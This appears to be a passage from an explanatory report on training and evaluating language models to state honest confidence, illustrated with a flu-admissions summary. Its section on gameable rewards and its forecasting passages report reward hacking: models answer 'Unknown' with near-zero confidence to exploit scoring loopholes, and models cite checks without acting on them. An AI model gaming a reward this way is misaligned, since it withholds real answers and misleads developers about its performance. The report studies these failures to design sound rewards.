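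In tests on five open models and three sets of questions, this improved calibration by up to 58% when the correction came from the same kind of question. Language models, not people, judged how confident each phrase in the list sounded, so human readers might respond differently.

The correction also adjusts equally confident answers by the same amount, even if one has better evidence behind it. An answer from fresh data and one from a rumor would both go from 90% to 75%. But the method accepts confidence estimates from other sources, so a developer could probably give it the 87% from the flu calculation and use it to choose suitable words.

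### Too many caveats or too much precision

People who dislike hedging worry that caveats will bury the answer. Their best evidence comes from the two studies of models' wording, which found that models' hedges are often uninformative. A vague hedge makes readers' estimates measurably less accurate. Suppose half of a model's headlines have a 90% chance of being true and half have a 30% chance, and the model writes "may" in all of them. If readers take "may" to mean 60%, the expected Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. If the model gave the two probabilities, the score would be 0.15.

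Professional standards support direct headlines. ODNI tells analysts to put the main message up front and not to "avoid difficult judgments" just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state findings as plain facts when the evidence is overwhelming.

The opposite worry is false precision. Terranova and colleagues compared four ways of getting confidence estimates from open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The percentages that the models stated were less well calibrated than hedging words, repeated sampling or the probabilities of the answer options, and they tended to be multiples of five. This is a good reason not to trust a percentage just because a model wrote one, though better calibration doesn't prove that the hedging words were more informative.

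A calculated percentage can also depend heavily on one assumption. The flu result assumes that admissions drift with a standard deviation of 10 a week. If the true figure were 5, the old count would get more weight and the chance of exceeding 100 would be 65%. If it were 20, the chance would be 93%.

Rounding avoids false precision better than replacing the number with a vague word, which hides the estimate and still doesn't tell the reader about the assumption behind it. Writing 85% instead of 87% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. To show how much the assumption matters, the model can give the range of results, as in "87%, or 65% to 93% depending on how fast admissions have been changing".

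Critics of caveats are right that most general warnings, such as "data may be incomplete", add little. A caveat is worth including if it would change the reader's estimate or what she does next. The age of the flu count is worth stating because it gives her a reason to ask for a newer count.

### The flu headline

Here is a bad version:

> Flu admissions have surged to 130 a week, with hospital reports, news coverage and pharmacy data all confirming the rise.

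This headline would give a reader no reason to check anything. It presents the highest figure as the answer, counts one hospital statement as two kinds of evidence, and treats pharmacy sales as admissions. It also leaves out the only official count, which was below 100.

A cautious version can be just as bad:

> While data are limited and the situation is evolving, some indicators suggest that flu admissions may potentially be elevated.

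This sentence is true, but the officer can't tell from it whether admissions are likely to be above 100 or which part of the data is weak.

A better version gives the answer first and then the reasons for doubt:

> Weekly flu admissions are probably above 100 now (about an 87% chance). The best estimate is 115, with a 95% range of 89 to 140. These figures allow for weaknesses in the evidence. The last official count, 90, is five weeks old. Pharmacy sales, an indirect measure, imply about 120. Two news reports give 130, but both repeat the same hospital statement. A new official count below about 98 would make it more likely that admissions are 100 or lower. If admissions have been changing more slowly than assumed, the chance that they are above 100 could be as low as 65%.

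The figure of 98 comes from combining the current estimate with a new count that has a standard deviation of 5. If the new count is 97.8, the combined estimate is exactly 100. The officer can therefore decide in advance what she would do with a new count.

In a real summary, the model should give the calendar date of the old count, because "five weeks old" will be wrong if someone forwards the text a week later.

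If there is room for only one sentence, it should keep the probability and the most useful caveat: "Flu admissions are probably above 100 a week (about 87%), but the last official count is five weeks old." Details about the proxy and the shared source can go in the text below.

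## Training models to state honest aggregate confidence

The 87% in the flu headline comes from a calculation. Most summaries have no such calculation behind them, so the model has to estimate how much confidence to state. Whether it reports that confidence honestly depends partly on what its developers rewarded during training.

### Why rewarding correct answers leaves no room for doubt

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. When the right answer is known, the usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

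Stated confidence doesn't affect an accuracy score. "Above 100, and I'm 55% sure" earns as much as "above 100, and I'm certain". Admitting ignorance earns 0, while a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that judging models by accuracy therefore rewards unwarranted guessing. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reviewed the tests behind popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

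One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. This teaches a model when to abstain, but not to report the probability the health officer needs.

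### A reward for the right percentage

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence with each answer and subtract a penalty for miscalibration. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and q is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score for a single case. If the answer's true chance of being correct is p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so

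expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence q equal to p, its chance of being correct. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be correct. With honest reporting, the expected reward is 0.64 for an answer with an 80% chance of being correct and 0.25 for one with a 50% chance. Claiming certainty about the 50% answer would reduce its expected reward to zero.

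The correctness term is essential. Without it, an answer given with an honest 80% confidence would have an expected reward of −0.16, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0, the highest possible reward. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to 0.04% or less on every set of questions.

### Rewards that models can game

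The log score is another proper scoring rule. It gives ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm. If it replaces the squared error, an honest model's expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, the expected reward is −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with near-zero confidence gets almost exactly 0, so it scores higher. This holds whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

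The problem arises at very low confidence, where a correct answer incurs a larger calibration penalty than a wrong one. Damani and colleagues prove that trying to be right is always the best strategy only if this difference never exceeds the points for a correct answer. Squared error meets this condition because the difference is at most 1, which equals the points for a correct answer. With the log score, the difference grows without limit as confidence approaches zero.

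Tan and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about supplied texts, some of which were missing relevant passages. The table shows the model's accuracy after training with each of five rewards.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
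| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Doubling the squared-error penalty gives a wrong answer a higher reward than the best answer whenever the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being correct. Under both of the rewards that models can game, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the formulas predict. Some models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. But the size of the effect is hard to predict, since doubling the penalty wiped out accuracy on one set of math problems and barely changed it on another.

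The last row shows that the log score can be made safe. When its weight is reduced to 0.19, gaming benefits the model only at confidences below about 0.5%, which a developer can forbid.

The same loophole appears when training forecasting models. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model trained only on the Brier score answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding a reward for accuracy gave the best results.

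A yes/no question about a fixed statement avoids the loophole, because the model can't choose which claim to give a probability for. If the officer asks for the chance that admissions exceed 100, the Brier score alone is a sound reward. But if the model writes its own headline, even RLCR gives safe headlines a higher reward. "Admissions are above 10" would earn almost 1, compared with 0.76 for "admissions are above 100" at 87%. The grader must therefore also check that the headline answers the question.

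### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each required two facts from a set of paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to create cases where doubt was warranted. They then tested the model on questions of the same kind with all the evidence present, and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and math.

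Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence. Lower is better. The classifier is a second model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are correct.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
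| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty in every answer. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

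Most of RLCR's gain came from lowering the model's confidence overall, which made it much less overconfident. RLCR cut the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, but stating 62% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.24. The model became only somewhat better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

The training reward affected calibration more than the prompt did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's calibration error was 0.09 even when it skipped that analysis.

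A calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers, so its confidences in different answers to the same question added up to more than 100%.

Later work found a larger loss of accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on math problems. Replacing correctness-only training with RLCR lowered math accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59.5% to 52.1% for a Llama model. Their own method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the method penalizes a gap between the model's confidence in its reasoning and in its answer. If the answer is wrong, it penalizes any confidence in the reasoning. For the Llama model, this recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and lowered the calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 0.28 to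 0.19.

However, those extra penalties mean the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model does best by stating 40% confidence in an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lowering the confidence of models that started out overconfident, and the same training would make an already calibrated model underconfident.

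A model may also fail to learn from a sound reward. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a 437-step RLCR-style run on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The runs were only lightly tuned, but a supervised method starting from the same model reduced calibration error to 0.031. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces, so it may make slow progress with a model that almost never states low confidence.

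The choice of proper scoring rule also matters in practice. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained the same model on the same news questions with each of five such rules. In theory, the same honest report earns the best expected score under all five, but the Brier-trained model was best at separating events that happened from those that didn't, while the log-trained model had the lowest calibration error.

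### SuffiCE: training confidence to follow the evidence

RLCR grades each answer separately. It never compares a model's confidence on the same question with good and bad evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, built a training method, SuffiCE, around that comparison:

1. Take one question and build several "evidence states", each with a different part of the evidence. A medical case might have the patient's history alone, the history plus an X-ray, or the history plus an X-ray and a biopsy.
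2. Have a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, answer ten times from each state, and grade the answers.
3. Use the share of correct answers as the target confidence for that state.
4. Show the model the state without telling it which one it is, and ask whether it has enough information to answer correctly. It can choose A (answer) or S (seek more). Its confidence is the probability it gives to A, divided by the total for A and S.
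5. Adjust the model so that this probability matches the target.

The last step uses a form of log score, but the model can't make its confidence look better by answering badly, because the frozen copy supplies the answers.

A success rate measured from ten samples is a rough training target. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. These errors average out over many states, so they make training noisier without biasing it.

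The researchers also give a formula for the error that ordinary calibration misses. Suppose a question has m evidence states. For any two of them, let δ be the change in the model's confidence minus the change in its real chance of success. Then, averaged over questions,

mean squared error = (average confidence − average success)² + sum of δ² / (2m²)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of states. The first term is the error in the question's overall difficulty. The second is the failure to follow the evidence.

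For example, suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time with weak evidence and 80% with strong evidence, but states 50% in both cases. Its average confidence is right, so the first term is zero. Its confidence should differ by 0.6 between the two cases but is the same in both, so the second term is (0.36 + 0.36)/8 = 0.09. A calibration test would miss this error because half of the model's 50% answers would be correct.

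The tests covered four models, two sets of medical cases and one set of questions that required three facts each. SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the untrained models. Just rescaling the untrained models' confidence achieved much of this reduction, but SuffiCE beat rescaling by 5% to 28%.

Its clearest advantage was that confidence followed the evidence more closely. On the three-fact questions, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success rose from 0.27 to 0.72 for Qwen3.8-27B. In one group of these questions, models with two of the three necessary paragraphs succeeded only 6% of the time. Their average confidence fell from 71% before training to 16% after. Before training, the model became more confident with each added paragraph, whether or not the question was now answerable.

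The gains on medical cases were smaller. In one, a two-day-old boy had a bowel disorder that only a biopsy could confirm.

| Evidence | Success rate | Untrained confidence | SuffiCE confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

SuffiCE recognized that the biopsy settled the question, but it was still far too confident with the history alone.

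Training needs varied evidence to work. When Li and colleagues trained a model only on cases with complete evidence, it did worse on every measure. But in their varied cases, the only fault was missing evidence. A developer who wanted confidence to fall for old counts, loose proxies or copied reports would need to build training cases with those faults.

If measuring success rates takes too many resources, a developer can train a model only on which of two inputs should get lower confidence. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs clean images with degraded versions and trains the model to be less confident about the degraded ones. A developer could do the same with a fresh and a stale copy of a report, though this wouldn't teach the model how much its confidence should fall.

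### LQET: training on where reports come from

Models can be trained to avoid double counting evidence using exact targets, because a program can calculate how much each report should change an ideal reader's belief. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this method, which they call Latent Quotient Evidence Training (LQET), on invented reports about yes/no facts. Each prompt gives a starting probability, each source's record, and links showing whether a report contains a new observation or relays an old one.

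For a source with c correct and w incorrect past reports, one new observation multiplies the odds by (c + 1)/(w + 1). This is the coin formula expressed as odds. If a source has been right seven times and wrong once, its report multiplies the odds by 4. Starting from 50%, the targets are:

| Evidence | Target |
|---|---|
| One observation | 80% |
| The same observation, relayed eight times | 80% |
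| Two observations from that source | 92% |
| Two observations from different sources with the same record | 94% |

Two observations from one source are slightly weaker evidence than two from different sources, even if the observations were made separately. Nobody knows exactly how reliable the source is, and if it is less reliable than its record suggests, both observations are less reliable too.

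LQET trains on several versions of each set of reports. Some versions have a target probability. For others, training only constrains how the model's answer compares with its answer to another version. Adding a relay must not change the answer, adding a new observation must move it by the calculated amount regardless of how many relays came before, and reordering the reports must not change it.

The researchers compared LQET with training on target probabilities alone, using two models with about 4 billion parameters. After old evidence was relayed eight times, the log-odds of the models trained without LQET had drifted by 1.0 to 1.1, enough to turn 50% into about 73% to 75%. LQET cut this drift by 89% to 91%, so 50% would become no more than 53%. It also reduced the error in responding to new evidence by 41% to 44%, but the remaining error was about 0.4 in log-odds, enough to turn a correct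 80% into 86%.

A model could avoid drift by ignoring every new report, so Huang and colleagues also compared the models' responses to pairs of reports that had the same author and finding and differed only in their stated origin. The LQET models had learned to use the links. They scored 0.78 and 0.77 on a scale where 0 is no difference in response and 1 is the right difference, while the ordinary models scored 0.03 and 0.07.

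The comparison slightly favors LQET, which trained on 13 versions of each case, while the ordinary method used seven. Its probabilities also became less accurate when the starting probabilities and source records were unlike those in training. More important for summaries, the prompts supplied links that were always correct, so the models never had to work out which reports shared an origin. The strongest models can already avoid double counting when a prompt gives them all the numbers, so this training is probably most useful for smaller models.

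### Matching hedges to internal confidence

SuffiCE and LQET compute a confidence number from the model's internal probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model in two stages to express its uncertainty in words.

First, the model writes a confidence score after each sentence. It is rewarded mainly for scores that match its internal confidence, which is estimated by repeated sampling. It also gets smaller rewards for accuracy, ordinary calibration and format.

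"Metacognitive" refers to an additional step, in which the model predicts what share of its own scores will match. Suppose it predicts 60% and the real share is 80%. The program calculates

Z = 1 − (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.96

When an answer's scores match the model's internal confidence better than the group average, the program multiplies the reward for that advantage by 1 + Z. Training therefore favors answers for which the model also judged its own performance accurately.

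In the second stage, another model replaces the scores with suitable hedges. A developer can change the hedging style without retraining.

The method improved the match between stated and internal confidence from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1 (a perfect match), averaged over ten sets of questions. After conversion to hedges, the scores were 0.82 and 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with a prompt designed to help. Without the metacognitive step, Llama reached 0.77 but Qwen fell to 0.51.

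A better match doesn't make the internal confidence more accurate. With the metacognitive step, the Brier score of Llama's internal confidence worsened from 0.20 to 0.26, while Qwen's improved from 0.26 to 0.19.

### Scoring each sentence of a long answer

Summaries contain many claims, and a single reward for the whole text is a poor way to train confidence in each. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) explains that when a model writes several answers to the same question, they make different claims, so differences in reward mostly reflect which claims each answer included. The paper instead takes one answer, corrects the confidence of any claim where that confidence was wrong, and trains the model to prefer the corrected version. The two versions make the same claims and differ only in confidence.

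*LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The training doesn't penalize a false sentence if the model gives it a low score. The paper tests the method on text the model writes itself and on text supplied in advance, and the supplied text makes comparisons between models fairer.

Neither kind of score measures how far the officer should trust the headline, which may depend on several sentences at once. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) comes closer by giving the text to a reader, or to a model simulating one, and asking for a forecast on a related question. The reward is the log score of that forecast. A flu summary would score highest if it led readers to assign the right probability to more than 100 admissions, whatever words it used. The approach depends on the simulated reader responding to hedges as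 people do.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Trainers can reward a headline about this week's admissions only after they learn the actual number. In the flu example, the official count might take more than a month. For a claim like "the treatment works", the decisive trial may never happen.

Developers have dealt with delay by training models on forecasts. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on events whose outcomes came later, and the model beat a 235-billion-parameter model on log score, Brier score and calibration. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents on live questions for eight consecutive days, using a reward based on the Brier score, and their forecasts generally improved.

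Training on old questions avoids the wait because the outcomes are already available. But Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that the model's original training data may include those outcomes. The model would then learn to recall outcomes instead of weighing evidence.

Luck can also make an honest forecast score worse than a reckless one. An officer who reads an 87% chance of more than 100 admissions should expect 100 or fewer about one time in eight. When that happens, an honest 87% receives a penalty of 0.76 and a reckless 10% receives only 0.01. A proper scoring rule corrects for this over many cases, but *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that outcomes alone are a sparse signal and may reinforce shortcuts. One result, described in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language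 Models* (2025), is that models can drift toward forecasts near 0% or 100% after enough passes over the same questions. The paper suggests stopping training early.

Some researchers instead reward models for meeting written criteria for good practice. For a flu summary, these might include checking the date of the count and tracing both news reports to their source. This gives immediate feedback even if the outcome is never known. But the model may learn to mention the checks without letting them change its confidence, as models did when they labeled medical documents outdated and followed them anyway. A criterion such as "the probability falls when the count is made older" would be harder to satisfy just by mentioning the checks.

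### When the training label is itself a proxy

With all of these rewards, the model does best on average by reporting the probability that the grader will mark its answer correct. If the grader relies on a proxy, the model becomes calibrated to the proxy.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the relation for imperfect human graders, and it works for any yes/no label:

rate marked true = s × true rate + α × (1 − true rate)

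where s is how often the grader marks true statements as true and α is how often it marks false ones as true. Suppose a developer has no final admissions figures and grades flu headlines by pharmacy sales. The index is above its threshold in 90% of weeks when admissions exceed 100, and in 30% of weeks when they don't. A headline with a true chance of 87% will then be marked true 82% of the time, and one with a true chance of 20% will be marked true 42% of the time. The reward teaches the model to say 82% and 42%.

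*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that this bias generally remains as more training data of the same kind is added, that taking a majority vote among graders need not remove it, and that adjusting a model to match graders' agreement can worsen its calibration to the truth. Majority votes also hide disagreement. If six experts in ten think the evidence supports a headline, the vote records it simply as true. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows that a model trained on such votes can look well calibrated against them but be much too confident given how the experts actually split.

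The formula can be turned around if someone knows the error rates:

true rate = (rate marked true − α) / (s − α)

In the example, (0.82 − 0.3)/0.6 gives back 87%. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies this kind of correction to each group of answers with similar confidence. Finding s and α still requires some cases where the true outcome is known, but far fewer than training does.

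The correction assumes that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the model's inputs. That assumption fails in the flu example if the pharmacy index, which the model reads, also supplies the labels. The model can then predict the labels perfectly by copying the index, and training will teach it to ignore the official count and the hospital data. No single pair of error rates can correct for this, so developers should keep the source of the labels out of the prompt.

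Stale labels do similar damage. Training against an answer key written before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* would reward a model for confidently stating the old law. Automatic graders also introduce errors. Damani and colleagues found that noisy checking of math answers could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which isn't an option for headlines written in prose.

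### From short questions to headlines

Most of this training uses questions with short answers that a program can check. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier work on training confidence dealt with single, immediate outputs, and none of it targeted an agent's eventual success on a long task. Drawing a headline conclusion from twenty mixed-quality documents is more like the long task than like producing a single, immediate output.

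Developers could combine the existing methods to train models on headlines directly. For each week of past flu seasons, a developer would collect the documents available at the time and use the final official count as the outcome. The model would state the chance that admissions exceeded 100 and be rewarded according to its Brier score. The developer could also create several versions of each week, with an older count, a missing proxy or an extra copy of a news report. The older count should usually move the model's probability closer to what the other evidence implies, and the extra copy shouldn't change it.

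Finding enough outcomes would be the hard part. Admissions in neighboring weeks are closely related, so ten winters of weekly data from one city contain far fewer independent outcomes than weeks. Adding more versions of each week doesn't help, because they all share one outcome. The developer would need data from many cities and several diseases, and would have to keep some of them out of training for a later audit.

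## Checking whether aggregate confidence is honest

A model trained on a sound reward can still state the wrong confidence on new inputs. The health officer's staff can check whether events the model gives "about an 87% chance" happen about that often by recording its predictions and the outcomes.

### Keeping a log

For each headline, the log should record the probability, the date the model gave it, the as-of date of every input, and a rule for deciding whether the headline came true. "Flu admissions are above 100" is too vague to settle, because hospitals revise their counts. A usable rule would be "true if the first official count for the week of January 11 is above 100".

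*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) attaches a rule like this to each of 287 questions. One question, set on July 1, 2026, asks whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%. Its rule takes the answer from the statistics office's August 13 release. The quarter had ended when the question was set, but nobody had published the figure. The officer's question is similar, because this week's patients are already in hospital but not yet in the official count.

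Staff should also log the weeks when the model declined to answer or gave no number. If the hard weeks are missing, the model's record will look better than it should. In the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined to answer some political questions, and each model's score covers only the questions it answered.

Long research reports are harder to log because, as Yuan and colleagues note, open-ended tasks have no answer key. Staff can log the claims they will be able to check against later figures, but a model may be calibrated on those claims and not on the rest.

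### How many headlines it takes

Suppose 80 of 100 headlines stated at 90% come true. The standard error of the 80% is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points, so the gap of 10 points is 2.5 standard errors. If the model's 90% were accurate, 80 or fewer headlines would come true only about 0.2% of the time.

If 16 of 20 headlines come true, the share is still 80%, but the standard error is about 9 points. A well-calibrated model would do that badly or worse 13% of the time, so 20 headlines are too few to show that the model is overconfident. Smaller gaps take longer to detect. If 85% of the headlines come true, the gap reaches two standard errors only after about 200 headlines, or nearly four years of weekly reports from one city.

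Those figures hold only if the headlines are independent, and headlines from one winter usually aren't. If a new flu strain makes the pharmacy index misleading, the model may be wrong for weeks in a row. By the formula for related reports, 100 headlines whose results have a correlation of 0.1 give only as much information as about 9 independent ones, which raises the standard error to 13 points. The log, like the training data, should therefore cover several cities and diseases.

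When staff group headlines by stated confidence, small groups make a model look worse calibrated than it is. With ten headlines at 90%, even a perfectly calibrated model will show an average gap of 7 points between stated confidence and actual accuracy by chance.

Grouping only by confidence can also hide errors that cancel out, such as the overconfidence Lin and colleagues found in agents' later steps. One agent, running Qwen2.5-32B, looked up answers to 300 questions and estimated at each step the chance that its final answer would be right. It was 17 points underconfident at the first step and 32 points overconfident at the sixth, although only 15 runs got that far. The overall calibration error of 0.125 doesn't show that the agent went from underconfident to overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (72% compared with 66%) but had a higher calibration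 error of 0.248. It would make sense to group the flu log's headlines by the age of the latest official count as well as by confidence.

Searching many small groups for the worst one can turn up a gap that is due to chance. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, tested GPT-4.1-nano on invented patients with either Alzheimer-type decline or depression. Overall, the model was right 93.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 78%. When conflicting evidence moderately favored Alzheimer-type decline, it was right in only 4 of 9 trials, with an average confidence of 73%. This may reflect a real weakness, but a model that was right 73% of the time would do that badly in about 7% of groups of nine, and this was the worst of 12 groups. The nine trials also covered just three patients, each with three versions of the prompt.

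### Splitting the Brier score

Staff should look at the three parts of the Brier score separately. If they group headlines by stated probability, then

Brier score = calibration penalty − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration penalty is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its headlines that came true, averaged over all headlines. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by (1 minus the overall share), which is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall share.

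Suppose admissions exceed 100 in 60 of 100 weeks. One model assigns a 60% probability to this every week. Another assigns 90% in 50 of the weeks, and admissions exceed 100 in 42 of them. It assigns 30% in the other 50, and admissions exceed 100 in 18 of those.

| Model | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 90% or 30% | 0.004 | 0.058 | 0.240 | 0.186 |

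The first model is perfectly calibrated but, like the forecaster who always said 30%, doesn't help the officer decide which week to open a ward. The other model is much more useful for that decision, even though it is slightly overconfident.

Choosing a forecast by calibration error alone can mean picking one with no information in it, as happened in a test by Lin and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B attempted 416 simulated household tasks and stated its chance of success at each step. A step from a successful run had a higher figure than one from a failed run only 29% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A standard recalibration method, which can't reverse the order of forecasts, turned them into nearly the same number. This cut the calibration error from 0.650 to below 0.001 and gave a Brier score of 0.098 (lower is better). A forecast that used only the step number had a higher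 calibration error (0.009) but a better Brier score (0.089), and it ranked successful runs higher 77% of the time.

The split also shows how much recalibration could help. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on events from the prediction market Polymarket. For events after its training cutoff, Claude Opus had a calibration penalty of 0.012, resolution of 0.034 and uncertainty of 0.215, for a Brier score of 0.193. Perfect recalibration would have improved the score only to 0.181. Any further improvement would require better separating likely events from unlikely ones.

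Opus's Brier score was worse, at 0.207, on older events, which might have been in its training data. But those outcomes were more evenly balanced, with an uncertainty of 0.233, so Opus beat the constant forecast by slightly more (0.026 compared with 0.022). Raw Brier scores are therefore a poor way to compare models that answered different questions.

### What recent evaluations found

Much of the field's testing still omits *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that papers on translation or summarization usually report quality scores without checking calibration. The usual calibration measures need only a confidence figure for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct.

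Forecasting tests come closest to testing a headline judgment because an agent has to turn several documents into one probability. The table includes results from Wang and colleagues, whose agents could search for evidence, and from Li and colleagues, whose models saw only the question. The trial results come from *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which tested forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed.

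| Questions | Model | Brier score | Simple forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| World events, with search | GPT-6 Astra | 0.173 | 0.250 (always 50%) |
| World events, with search | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.181 | 0.250 (always 50%) |
| World events, with search | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.233 | 0.250 (always 50%) |
| Market questions, no search | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 (base rate) |
| Market questions, no search | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 | 0.216 (base rate) |
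| Cancer trials | Claude, GPT-5.5, Gemini | 0.101–0.130 | 0.193 (base rate) |
| Cancer trials | DeepSeek | 0.223 | 0.193 (base rate) |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar Brier scores, but Astra's calibration error was 0.058 and Opus's was 0.110. An officer who acts on the stated percentages should therefore prefer Astra more strongly than the Brier scores alone would justify.

Search improved the Brier scores of all eight models Wang and colleagues tested. On the 54 questions with a Polymarket price, the leading agents did about as well as the market, although 54 questions are too few to rank them. On 76 of the 287 questions, the models' average score was worse than always forecasting 50%, with or without search. On some of these questions, the models gave more weight to a specific but unofficial report than to a newer official statement. On others, they applied a correct fact to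 the wrong case, such as using one coin's production timeline to forecast another's.

In the cancer-trial test, DeepSeek's problem was instead that it answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Recalibration improved its Brier score from 0.223 to 0.148, so its answers contained useful information even though its stated confidence was too extreme. The other models were too cautious on average, with mean forecasts as low as 66% although 75% of the trials were completed.

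### Changing the inputs

Staff can test evidence sensitivity without waiting for outcomes by changing one property of the inputs, running the model again and checking whether the probability moves as it should. The table starts from the corrected flu estimate, which gives an 87% chance that admissions exceed 100.

| Change to the inputs | Expected movement | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hospital statement, the strongest input | Down | 59% |
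| Make the hospital statement five weeks old | Down | 75% |
| Replace it with emergency visits that imply 130, adding an error with an sd of 20 | Down | 77% |
| Date the official count this week | Down | 8% |
| Make the official count ten weeks old | Up | 91% |
| Swap the sds of the official count and the hospital statement | Up | Over 99% |
| Add a third news report of the hospital statement | None | 87% |
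| Remove one of the two news reports | None | 87% |
| Reprint the old count in a bulletin dated today | None | 87% |
| Reverse the order of the documents | None | 87% |

Worse evidence can raise a probability. Making the official count older raises the chance that admissions exceed 100 to 91%, because the count is the only input below 100 and now gets less weight. It also widens the standard deviation from 12.9 to 14.0, so the model should be more confident that admissions exceed 100 but less confident about the exact number. A test that required lower confidence whenever a document was older would wrongly fail a model that did this.

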